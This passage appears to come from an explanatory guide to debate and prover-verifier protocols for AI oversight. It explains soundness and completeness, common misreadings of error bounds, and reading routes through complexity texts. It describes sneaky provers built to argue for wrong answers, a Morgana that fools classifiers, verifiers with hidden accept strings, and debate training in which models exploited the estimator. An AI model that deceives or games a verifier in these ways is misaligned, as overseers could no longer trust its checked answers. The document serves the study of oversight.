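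*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax. One model learns only to solve problems, and a second rewrites its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. A sneaky rewriter is given the right answer so that it can avoid it and argue for a wrong one. The paper includes a theorem that the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the cases in which the verifier is complete and sound and the honest rewriter is faithful to the original solution.

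### Features that could mislead

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) states a theorem in terms of error rates measured on data. Arthur, the classifier, sees only part of each input. Merlin, a helpful network, picks a part that will help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana, a hostile one, tries to make him name the wrong class. Arthur may also decline to answer. Completeness is the share of inputs on which he is right with Merlin's help, and the soundness error is the share on which Morgana fools him. Both are calculated separately for each class, and the worst class's figure counts.

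The theorem gives a lower bound on how reliably a feature Merlin shows indicates the right class. Suppose there are two equally common classes, Arthur fails to recognize 5% of inputs even with Merlin's help, and Morgana fools him on 5%. If Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding suitable features and the data are well behaved, the bound is 90%. If she is only a tenth as successful, the bound falls to 60%, and if she is a hundredth as successful, it falls to 11%.

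Morgana's skill is hard to establish. In the simplest version of the method, she tries random features until one fools Arthur or she runs out of attempts. If one in 10,000 features would fool him on any given input, a Morgana with 1,000 attempts succeeds less than 10% of the time, while a perfect Morgana would always succeed. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the method, notes that an exhaustive search for the best Morgana isn't feasible on high-dimensional data.

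The data can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose 100 cat photos each contain a tag with a different number, and one of 100 dog photos contains all 100 tags. Each tag appears in one cat photo and one dog photo, so it gives no information about the class. If Arthur answers "cat" whenever he sees a tag, he is right about every cat, and Morgana can fool him on only one dog in 100. The theorem has a correction factor for this effect, which lowers the bound just as a weak Morgana does.

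### The definitions side by side

Only Amit and colleagues keep the verifier fixed. The other four papers train it, and their measured results are for the cheating provers that training or search produced.

| Paper | Completeness as defined | Soundness as defined | What was proved | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | some prover leads the verifier to the right answer on every input | no prover gets a "yes" on any false claim | both properties hold exactly at Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier chooses first, before the prover and before the input is known, if a perfect verifier is available | share of true claims accepted and false claims rejected, against new attacks on a frozen verifier |
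| Wäldchen and colleagues | with Merlin's help, Arthur is right on at least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in each class | a given Morgana fools Arthur on at most ε_s of the inputs in each class | a lower bound on how informative Merlin's features are, which depends on Morgana's skill and on the data | both error rates on a data set, against the Morgana that training or search produced |
| Kirchner and colleagues | the helpful prover solves every problem and gets the top score | every incorrect solution from the same family of models scores 0 | both properties hold exactly at equilibria led by the verifier, if provers can be any deterministic functions | training steps a cheater needs, and how accurately people judge solutions in 45 seconds |
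| Amit and colleagues | an honest prover always convinces the verifier of the right answer | for every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s over the coins | a model with Verifiability β is right on at least β − s of the questions; the verifier's soundness needs its own proof | Verifiability, averaged over questions |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | the verifier accepts each true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c | against any prover, the verifier rejects each false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s | valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria led by the verifier under a worst-case loss | accuracy on a test set, and share of items the verifier gets wrong ten times out of ten, against trained provers |

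## Which readings of soundness, completeness and error bounds are mistaken?

Papers on debate and trained provers use the same words for different probabilities, so it is easy to think a bound guarantees more than its proof supports. Nobody appears to have measured how often readers, reviewers or authors make this mistake. The examples below show only that it happens, or that a paper's wording makes it easy to make.

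### The chance that an accepted claim is false

A soundness error of 1/3 means that when a claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/3. It does not mean that a third of accepted claims are false, since that fraction also depends on how many of the claims the verifier sees are false.

Suppose 10% of claims are true, c = 1 and s = 1/3. Out of 1,000 claims, the verifier accepts all 100 true ones and up to 300 of the 900 false ones, so an accepted claim may be true with probability only 0.25. In general, if a share t of the claims is true, this probability is at least

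tc / (tc + (1 − t)s).

If the verifier instead makes ten runs and accepts only when all ten accept, s falls to 1/59,049 and the probability rises to 0.9998. But ten runs are not enough when true claims are very rare.

| Share of claims that are true | Accepted claim is true, one run | Accepted claim is true, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.75 | 0.99998 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.998 |
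| 1 in a million | 0.000003 | 0.06 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol for uncertain human answers has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. If 10% of claims are true, winning one debate may raise the probability that Alice's claim is true to only 14%. A majority vote over 231 debates reduces each error to 1%. If Alice wins that vote, the probability is at least 92%, so up to 8% of accepted claims could still be false.

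*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines both kinds of error correctly but adds that a small soundness error "makes acceptance reliable". This mistake matters little in one group of its tasks, where the soundness error is below 2^(−23), about one in 8.4 million. Even if only one claim in a thousand were true, an accepted claim would be true with probability above 0.9998. But an AI agent that could submit ten million wrong answers might get one accepted.

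Readers who mistake the soundness error for the share of accepted claims that are false will trust the verifier too much on hard questions, where most proposed answers are wrong.

### An average over questions

A soundness error limits the verifier's probability of accepting each false claim separately. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of the false claims in a test, that doesn't establish a soundness error of 5%, or that three runs would reduce the error to one in 8,000.

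Suppose a test contains 1,000 false claims. Judge A accepts each one with probability 5%, using fresh coins every time. Judge B always accepts the same 50 and rejects the other 950. In a single run, both judges accept about 50 claims. If we run each judge three times and let a claim through only when the judge accepts it every time, judge A lets through an average of one claim per eight tests, while judge B still lets through 50 in every test.

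*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), a paper on Merlin–Arthur classifiers, defines soundness as the probability that nobody can convince Arthur on a random example from outside the class. This average is easy to estimate on a test set, as the paper says. However, no test set can establish a bound for every input. Even for the average, finding no errors on 1,000 false claims is weak evidence, because a system with a true error rate of 0.3% would produce that result 5% of the time.

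Judges with systematic biases behave like judge B. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, language-model judges agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A false answer that wins because it is long will probably win again with the same judge.

Majority votes over evidence also rely on independence. If nine pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If all nine rely on the same data set and are wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, describes this weakness in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed the weakness as an open problem. The post's author does not work on debate, and nobody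 who does had checked the argument.

This mistake leads readers of a debate result to run repetitions that don't help. An easy test is to rerun the judge on the false claims it accepted. If it keeps accepting the same ones, more runs won't lower the error.

### Every prover, and every prover that someone trained

Researchers who attack a frozen verifier and fool it 1% of the time may report a soundness of 99%. Their attack shows only that the soundness error is *at least* 1%. A reader who knows the classical definition could take the figure to mean that no prover can fool the verifier more than 1% of the time, which would require a soundness theorem to prove.

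A verifier's measured error can be 0 even when its soundness error is 1. Suppose a verifier works perfectly except that it accepts any message containing one particular 100-bit string. A billion random attempts would find the string with probability below 10^(−21), and training wouldn't help, because a cheater that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The measured error would be 0. But the soundness error is 1, because one possible prover sends the string every time.

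The definition used by Kirchner and colleagues covers only provers from the same family of models, so it leaves out larger models, search programs and people who study the verifier for a month. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* proposes that an auditor establish soundness by trying to fool the classifier. The result therefore depends on the auditor's skill.

Repeating one kind of attack provides limited evidence of soundness. Suppose researchers train 20 cheating provers from different random seeds and all of them fail. If 13% of such training runs produced a successful cheater, all 20 would still fail about 6% of the time. The failures also provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

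This mistake does the most harm when a developer keeps a verifier and replaces the prover with a newer model. A theorem that covers every prover still applies, but a measured error rate may not, because nobody has tested the verifier against a prover as capable as the new model.

### A winning strategy that training may not find

A completeness of 0.95 means that some strategy wins 95% of its debates. It should not be read as a forecast that a truthful model will win that often. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an efficient honest strategy exists, but they expect an honest model only "if training succeeds".

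Training could fail simply because the reward for honesty is small. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, with ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/256. If payoffs in individual debates have a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 65,000 debates for an average of 1/256 to be two standard errors above zero. Training doesn't require measuring the average this precisely, but the guaranteed reward is still small compared with the variation between debates, which makes it hard to learn from.

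Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*. Both roles started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with the estimator updated in each one and the prover in every fifth, so the prover was updated at most 20 times. They report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of arguing truthfully.

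Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theorem do not reliably become something that gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment used a small model and little training, so it can't settle the second point. It also trained the estimator only to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts, whereas the theorem has both players come close to their best payoffs in the debate game. They also worked from the 2025 version of the theorem, which needed a correction. The experiment shows that one attempt at training failed, and neither supports nor refutes the mathematics.

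Hammond and Adam-Day argue more generally that the worst-case losses in their theorems make the equilibria hard to reach.

Soundness can also hold when completeness fails. A verifier that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0 but is useless. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, raised the same distinction in a comment on the forum post introducing the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She wrote that the paper should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She had always thought of them as a problem for completeness, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. It is difficult to do this without also ignoring honest arguments that look similar.

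Someone who reads completeness as a training result will overlook what else a developer would need before a debate theorem could support a claim about a trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even then, the sketch relies on continued training during use and covers only settings where a single mistake is not a disaster.

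### A complexity class and what a model can solve

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE concerns what a polynomial-time judge can decide when both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It is easy to misread as a claim that a model trained by debate can solve PSPACE problems.

Suppose the debaters argue over a formula with 60 alternating variables, and an honest debater can do no better than try every combination. At a billion combinations per second, this takes about 37 years. With 80 variables it takes 38 million years, although the judge's work hardly changes. The logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* also doesn't count the debaters' work.

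*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* expresses the hope that complexity classes would show how far beyond human ability different training methods could go. One reader took a sentence in the post to mean that a polynomial-time strategy could solve the problems. The author replied that the model had unlimited resources and reworded the sentence.

In the debate theorem of Irving and colleagues, only the judge is limited to polynomial time. Guan and Hou mistakenly write that the theorem is for debate "between polynomial-time agents". If the honest debaters were also limited to polynomial time, the theorem would prove that P = PSPACE. The honest strategies for Alice and Bob would be two polynomial-time programs, which we could run against each other and score with the judge's rule. Alice's program beats every opponent when the right answer is yes, and Bob's does when it is no, so the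 winner would show the right answer. This procedure would solve any PSPACE problem in polynomial time.

Doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debaters to polynomial time, but its claimed benefit is only that it needs fewer human answers, not that it can decide every problem in PSPACE.

A judge can benefit only from computation that the debaters can do. A reader who misses this may expect debate to produce abilities that the models lack.

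### Soundness of 0.1 and soundness of 0.9

In many theory papers, "soundness" is the probability of accepting a false claim, so lower is better. Readers may assume the opposite because higher completeness is usually better. Consider a verifier that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If we ignore whether these figures are averages, three of the works above would describe it as follows.

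| Work | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | completeness 0.9 | soundness 0.1 |
| *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* | completeness 0.9 | soundness 0.9 |
| *Short Quantum Games* | completeness error 0.1 | soundness error 0.1 |

*Short Quantum Games*, a thesis on interactive proofs, uses c for the completeness error, while most papers use c for the probability of accepting a true claim. Perfect completeness is therefore c = 0 in the thesis and c = 1 in those papers.

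When Brown-Cohen and colleagues write "completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5", the 2/5 must be the soundness error, the maximum probability of accepting a false claim. If it were the minimum probability of rejecting one, false claims could be accepted with probability 3/5, which is also the minimum for true claims.

If one paper reports the probability of accepting a false claim and another reports the probability of rejecting one, two equally good verifiers can appear in a table as "soundness 0.1" and "soundness 0.9". Converting every figure into the probability of accepting a false claim avoids the confusion.

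### Slips in published papers

The current version of *AI safety via debate* by Irving and colleagues still contains the formula #P ⊊ PSPACE. This is technically incorrect because it puts a class of counting functions strictly inside a class of yes-or-no problems.

Even the corrected containment, P^#P ⊆ PSPACE, is not known to be strict. Since P ⊆ P^#P, proving it strict would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. The debate theorem doesn't depend on the mistake, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that debate has a proven advantage over a judge working alone.

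*Trust but Verify* gives two error bounds that, if the rounds of a conversation are independent, belong to different rules for reaching a verdict. For a conversation of T rounds, the probability of accepting a true claim is given as at least 1 − p^T, where p is the probability of a challenge in each round. The probability of accepting a false claim is given as at most q^T, where q is the probability that the claim slips through a round. Together, these bounds would make both errors shrink exponentially as the conversation gets longer. The table shows the mismatch for ten rounds with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5.

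| The verifier accepts if | True claim accepted | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| every round passes without a challenge | 35% | 0.1% |
| at least eight rounds pass | 93% | 5.5% |
| at least one round passes | almost always | 99.9% |

The formula for false claims matches the top row, and the formula for true claims matches the bottom row. A threshold in between reduces both errors as the number of rounds grows, but more slowly than the formulas suggest. The experiments in *Trust but Verify* don't depend on the formulas.

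*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the strict rule, in which one failed check means rejection, and correctly accounts for its effect on true claims. Each further check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a person tests a claimed matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector of 0s and 1s. Done correctly, each test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, but the person makes a mistake in 5% of the tests. After five tests, a wrong product survives with probability at most about 5%, and a correct one with probability 77%. After ten tests, these figures fall to 0.3% and 60%. Someone who believes that longer reviews reduce both errors would therefore lengthen the review and unintentionally reject more good work.

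### Questions to ask about a stated bound

- Does the number give the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, or that it rejects one?
- Does the probability come from the verifier's coins, from the choice of questions, or from random choices in training?
- Does the bound cover every prover, every prover with limited computing power, or only the provers that someone trained?
- Does the proof assume that one party is honest, and how much computation does that party need?
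- Did anyone train a model to play the honest strategy, or does the theorem only show that one exists?
- Would a second run on the same claim be independent of the first, and what rule turns several runs into one verdict?
- What share of the claims that reach the verifier is true, and how many attempts does a prover get?
- If the result promises efficiency, does it count human answers, bits read, or the running time of the verifier or the prover?

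## Which books, notes and courses teach this, and in what order?

Debate papers rarely send readers to a textbook. Irving and colleagues' proof that debate reaches PSPACE relies on Theorem 8.9 of Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* (2013), which turns a PSPACE question into a formula that two debaters can play as a game. Chen and colleagues refer readers to Chapter 3 of a monograph by Justin Thaler for how to extend a database to a low-degree polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mostly cite the original research papers, but they also recommend a 2018 survey by Goldreich on doubly efficient proofs. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists seven references, four earlier works on debate and three research papers on circuits and randomness.

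Citations show which result an author needed, but not how the author learned the subject. The UK AI Security Institute's page on complexity theory is aimed more directly at newcomers. It groups open problems and includes suggestions for learning more about each group. It suggests seven works for debate protocols, all from 2018 or later and about overseeing AI, and three for prover–verifier games. It lists no complexity textbook, though the problems assume more background than a newcomer would have. One is to remove a factor from the size of the estimator's circuit in prover-estimator debate, and another is to find out whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could bring back cross-examination.

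Thaler (2023) says that *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* began as notes for a 2015 workshop, grew through two runs of his course at Georgetown University, and reached its present form with feedback from two online reading groups in 2021 and 2022. Those readers probably wanted to understand cryptographic proofs, so their experience doesn't show that the book suits someone who wants to read about debate. The reading order below is therefore based on what each resource covers and assumes, not on how well learners did with it.

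### Three textbooks

Sipser's book is the easiest place to start. It assumes some practice with proofs but no earlier course in the theory of computation. Its chapters on time and space explain P, NP, PSPACE and completeness slowly, with many examples, and later chapters introduce oracles, alternation and interactive proofs. It covers only interactive proofs with a single prover of unlimited power, so it leaves out separated provers and arguments.

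Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2009) is a graduate textbook, and a 2007 draft is free online. Chapter 8 covers interactive proofs, including their definition, public coins, IP = PSPACE and multiple provers. It's the best single chapter for a reader who already knows the basic complexity classes. The book came out just after the first work on doubly efficient proofs, so readers need a later source for those. The draft is also inconsistent about which number it calls "soundness".

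Goldreich's *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective* (2008) has a long chapter on probabilistic proof systems. The book explains the reasons for its definitions at greater length than the other two, so it is slow as an introduction but useful to anyone who wants to change a definition.

### Thaler's monograph

Thaler assumes only modular arithmetic, some facts about finite fields and groups, and basic probability, but warns that readers need considerable comfort with theorems and proofs. He aims to explain how cryptographers build short one-message proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true.

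Chapter 2 is a good place to begin because it has no prover. Two people who trust each other each hold a file of a million characters and want to know whether the files are identical. Alice treats her characters as the coefficients of a polynomial. She picks a random point modulo a prime just above 10^12 and sends Bob the point and the polynomial's value there. Bob checks whether his own polynomial has the same value at that point. Alice sends 80 bits instead of 7 million, and two different files pass as equal with probability below one in a million. The sum-check protocol also relies on the fact that two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so a reader who understands this example already knows its main idea.

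Readers of debate papers need Section 4.2 of Thaler's manuscript, which contains the protocol for counting a formula's satisfying assignments, and Section 4.5.5, which contains the theorem that IP = PSPACE. Thaler says first-time readers can skip Sections 4.2 to 4.5 because later chapters don't depend on them. Readers of debate papers can instead skip Chapter 10 and almost everything from Chapter 12 on. The parts they need take up fewer than 60 of the manuscript's 300-odd pages.

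The book covers two topics only briefly. Section 8.5, on MIP = NEXP, is about a page long, so readers who want the proof will need another source. Graph non-isomorphism, usually the first example in a complexity course, appears only in Section 11.3, as an example of zero knowledge. The 2022 published edition and the free 2023 manuscript have the same section numbers.

### Courses and lecture notes

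Alessandro Chiesa's online course at EPFL, *Foundations of Probabilistic Proofs*, has 27 sets of slides, numbered 00 to 26, with worksheets for most of them. It assumes basic algorithms, discrete probability, some algebra, and classes such as P, NP and BPP. Lecture 00 ends with pointers to background reading for people who lack these. Lectures 00 to 04, 06, 11, 22, 23 and 25 are directly relevant to debate papers. Most of the others construct ever shorter proofs for cryptography or prove the PCP theorem.

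Slides are hard to learn from alone. Recordings of an online version that Chiesa taught in 2020 are also free, but the lectures are numbered differently. For instance, the conversion from private to public coins is the fourth lecture in the recordings and Lecture 22 in the slides. Thaler's videos are shorter. Thaler says two of about an hour each cover much of Chapters 2 to 4, and a third of about 90 minutes covers much of Chapters 7 to 10.

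Ryan O'Donnell's recorded graduate lectures at Carnegie Mellon cover complexity theory in general. They suit readers who struggle with complexity classes and reductions rather than with proof systems.

Kalai teaches proof systems at MIT from a cryptographer's point of view, emphasizing arguments and the checking of long computations. Her 2025 notes on the sum-check protocol give the clearest short proof of its soundness among the sources here. The 2026 MIT notes work through a run of the protocol modulo 7, including the prover's mistake described earlier, and are easier to follow with pencil and paper. Jin's 2024 notes are similarly helpful for doubly efficient proofs.

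### Where to find each idea

The second column gives section numbers in Thaler's monograph, and the third gives Chiesa's lecture numbers. A dash means the idea doesn't appear in the table of contents or the lecture summaries.

| Idea | Thaler | EPFL slides | Also useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and soundness | 3.1 | 01 | Arora and Barak, chapter 8 |
| TQBF is complete for PSPACE | – | 03 | Sipser, Theorem 8.9; Bun's notes |
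| Graph non-isomorphism | 11.3 | 01 | Arora and Barak, chapter 8 |
| Public and private coins | – | 22 | Arora and Barak, chapter 8 |
| Polynomials that rarely agree | 2.1, 3.4 | 02 | |
| Sum-check protocol | 4.1 | 02 | Kalai's notes; MIT's notes |
| IP = PSPACE | 4.5.5 | 03 | Shen's three-page article |
| Parallel repetition | – | 25 | Goldreich (2025) for one prover |
| Separated provers and NEXP | 8.1, 8.5 | 11, 25 | Babai and colleagues |
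| Probabilistically checkable proofs | 9.1 | 06, 19–21 | |
| Arguments and Kilian's protocol | 3.2, 9.2 | 06 | Kalai's lectures |
| Fiat–Shamir | Chapter 5 | – | |
| Doubly efficient proofs | 4.6 | 04 | Jin's notes; Goldreich's 2018 survey |
| Competing provers | – | – | Irving and colleagues; Chandra and colleagues |
| Relativization | – | – | Fortnow; Chang and colleagues |
| Average-case guarantees | – | – | Amit and colleagues |

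Chiesa's Lecture 11 proves that PCP = NEXP, not that MIP = NEXP, but the main ideas are the same.

### What the courses leave out

The last three rows of the table are the ideas that debate papers use most.

The shortest way to start on competing provers is to read Section 2.2 of Irving and colleagues' paper, then Chandra and colleagues' paper on alternating machines. Li and colleagues list the older literature in their related work, including a 2013 paper by Canetti and others about a client who gives the same computation to several servers and can find the right answer as long as one server is honest. This setting is close to debate about a program and easier to picture. Feige and Kilian's 1997 paper needs more care because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, its protocols for PSPACE use algebra that doesn't relativize, so a reader can't simply replace part of the computation with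 a person's judgement.

Sipser's textbook and Arora and Barak's introduce oracles mainly to show why certain kinds of proof can't settle whether P equals NP. Neither covers the case where the oracle stands for a person, which is the subject of "Why do debate papers ask whether a result survives an oracle?". The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute discusses that case in a forum post that Chen and colleagues quote and that takes less than an hour to read. Fortnow's paper is a good next step, and Chang and colleagues give the full proof for random oracles. The "random oracle model" in Thaler's Section 5.1 concerns hash functions and the Fiat–Shamir step, not human judgement.

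Arora and Barak's chapter on average-case complexity is about how hard problems are on typical inputs, but readers of debate papers also need to understand average-case guarantees about how often a protocol goes wrong on typical questions. The technical overview in Li and colleagues' paper explains the difference in a paragraph. Amit and colleagues are a good second source because they use both kinds of guarantee side by side.

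Complexity courses also tend to leave out two subjects that newer debate papers need. One is equilibria and how players might learn them. Li and colleagues cite Xinyi Chen and others (2023) for algorithms that learn the equilibrium of a debate game with a feasible amount of computing and judging, even when the number of strategies is exponential. The other is query complexity, the study of how many positions of an input an algorithm has to look at. Li and colleagues take their measure of sensitivity from this field and define the measure in their Section 3.3 for readers who haven't seen it.

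### A proof to run

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a formal proof of the main theorem in their Section 6, on debate with human answers that vary at random. The proof is in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Google DeepMind hosts the code in a public repository. Anyone who installs Lean can download and build the project to check the whole proof again. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, and if the proof has a gap, that list includes Lean's placeholder for missing steps.

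The best way to read a formal proof is backwards. Start with the final theorem, look up each definition it uses, and leave the proofs themselves to the computer. What the computer can't check is whether the definitions mean what the paper's readers think they mean, so a reader should compare them with Sections 3, 4 and 6 of the paper. Some questions to settle are:

- Does the theorem allow a cheating debater unlimited computing power?
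- Where does the assumption about small changes in the answers' probabilities enter, and over what range of changes must it hold?
- Which constants does the code use in place of the paper's?
- Are repeated answers to the same question independent?

The last question matters most in practice. Section 3 of the paper assumes that they are, and Lean can't check whether people with a shared bias would behave that way.

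The formalization covers the main result of the paper's Section 6, but not the protocols for fixed human answers in Section 5 or those in Section 7, where a model proposes a solution and then defends it.

Readers who already program can learn by weakening one assumption in the code's final theorem, building the project, and seeing which step fails first.

### Three routes

The hours below are the author's estimates for a reader who knows some machine learning and can follow a mathematical proof. They could easily be off by half in either direction. Each route builds on the one before.

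**To follow a debate paper's claims: about 13 hours**

1. Sipser's chapters on time and space, up to Theorem 8.9, or Bun's notes on the same material (5 hours).
2. Thaler's Chapter 2 and Sections 3.1 to 3.3, with the first of his videos (3 hours).
3. Chiesa's Lecture 01 (1 hour).
4. Section 2 of Irving and colleagues (1 hour).
5. The forum post on relativization, then Sections 1 to 4 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (3 hours).

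This route leaves out the proof that IP = PSPACE, which is in "How can one prover convince a weak verifier of any PSPACE claim?". Debate papers often mention the theorem, but the basic debate theorem doesn't use it, and the proof takes longer than anything else at this level.

*Exercise.* In doubly-efficient debate, soundness requires one honest Bob who wins against every Alice. If a paper requires only that for every Alice there is a Bob who wins, what has changed, and which protocol has a guarantee of this kind? The answer is in "How much work may a protocol demand of the honest side?".

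**To check its proofs: about 70 more hours**

1. Thaler's Sections 3.4, 3.5, 4.1, 4.2, 4.5.5 and 4.6, with the exercises at the end of Chapters 3 and 4 (20 hours).
2. Chiesa's Lectures 02, 03, 04, 22 and 25, with the worksheets (15 hours).
3. Arora and Barak's chapter 8 (12 hours).
4. Fortnow, then Chang and colleagues (8 hours).
5. Sections 5 and 6 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sections 3 to 5 of Li and colleagues, line by line (15 hours).

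The first three items deliberately overlap a lot, because reading a second account of the same proof is the quickest way to find the steps you accepted without understanding. The last item combines an older proof with a recent one. Li and colleagues' paper is only weeks old, so readers may still find mistakes in it.

One exercise is to write a program for the sum-check protocol modulo 101 and run it on the earlier example, (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ ¬(x1 ∧ x3), which has four satisfying choices, then write the best prover you can for the false claim that there are five. The verifier has 101³ = 1,030,301 possible sequences of random numbers, few enough to try them all. The best cheating prover succeeds on exactly 40,301 of them, which is the 3.91% given earlier. If your program finds fewer, the prover is missing chances to cheat, for instance by sending a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at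 one point when it could agree at two. If it finds more, the verifier is missing a check, most likely the one on the degree. Open-source implementations of several protocols from Thaler's book, including this one, are available for comparison.

**To write new protocols: about 160 more hours**

1. Several provers and checkable proofs: Thaler's Sections 8.1, 9.1 and 9.2, Chiesa's Lectures 06, 11 and 23, and Babai and colleagues on NEXP (40 hours).
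2. Query complexity, game theory and online learning, as far as the chosen problem requires (40 hours).
3. The full proofs of prover-estimator debate and of Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols (40 hours).
4. The Lean formalization, including enough Lean to change a definition and repair what breaks (40 hours).

The three routes together take about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, which only prepares a reader to start on a research problem. The UK AI Security Institute's page is a good source of problems. Choosing one before starting the second item helps, because work on the size of the estimator requires online learning, while adding cross-examination depends more on multi-prover proofs.

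Lean comes last because it is useful only to people who intend to state their own theorems. For everyone else, reading the final theorem and its definitions is probably enough, and takes two or three hours.

As an exercise, suppose the rule in Li and colleagues' example of 99 studies requires at least 66 supporting studies instead of a majority, and Alice says that 80 support the claim. How should Bob choose a study, how often will he catch a lie, and how many questions would any other checker need?

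If the claim is false, at most 65 studies support it, so at least 15 of Alice's 80 are lies. Bob should pick one of the 80 at random, which catches her with probability at least 15/80, so the sensitivity is 80/15, or about 5.3. If three levels of sub-claims all work this way, a single run catches her with probability about 1/152, and 697 runs catch her with 99% probability. By Li and colleagues' lower bound, any checker that is right 99% of the time and treats human judgement as a black box needs at least 149 questions. The harder half of the exercise is to prove that bound for the new rule without copying the steps for the majority, and then to look for an assumption about the judge that would allow fewer questions.
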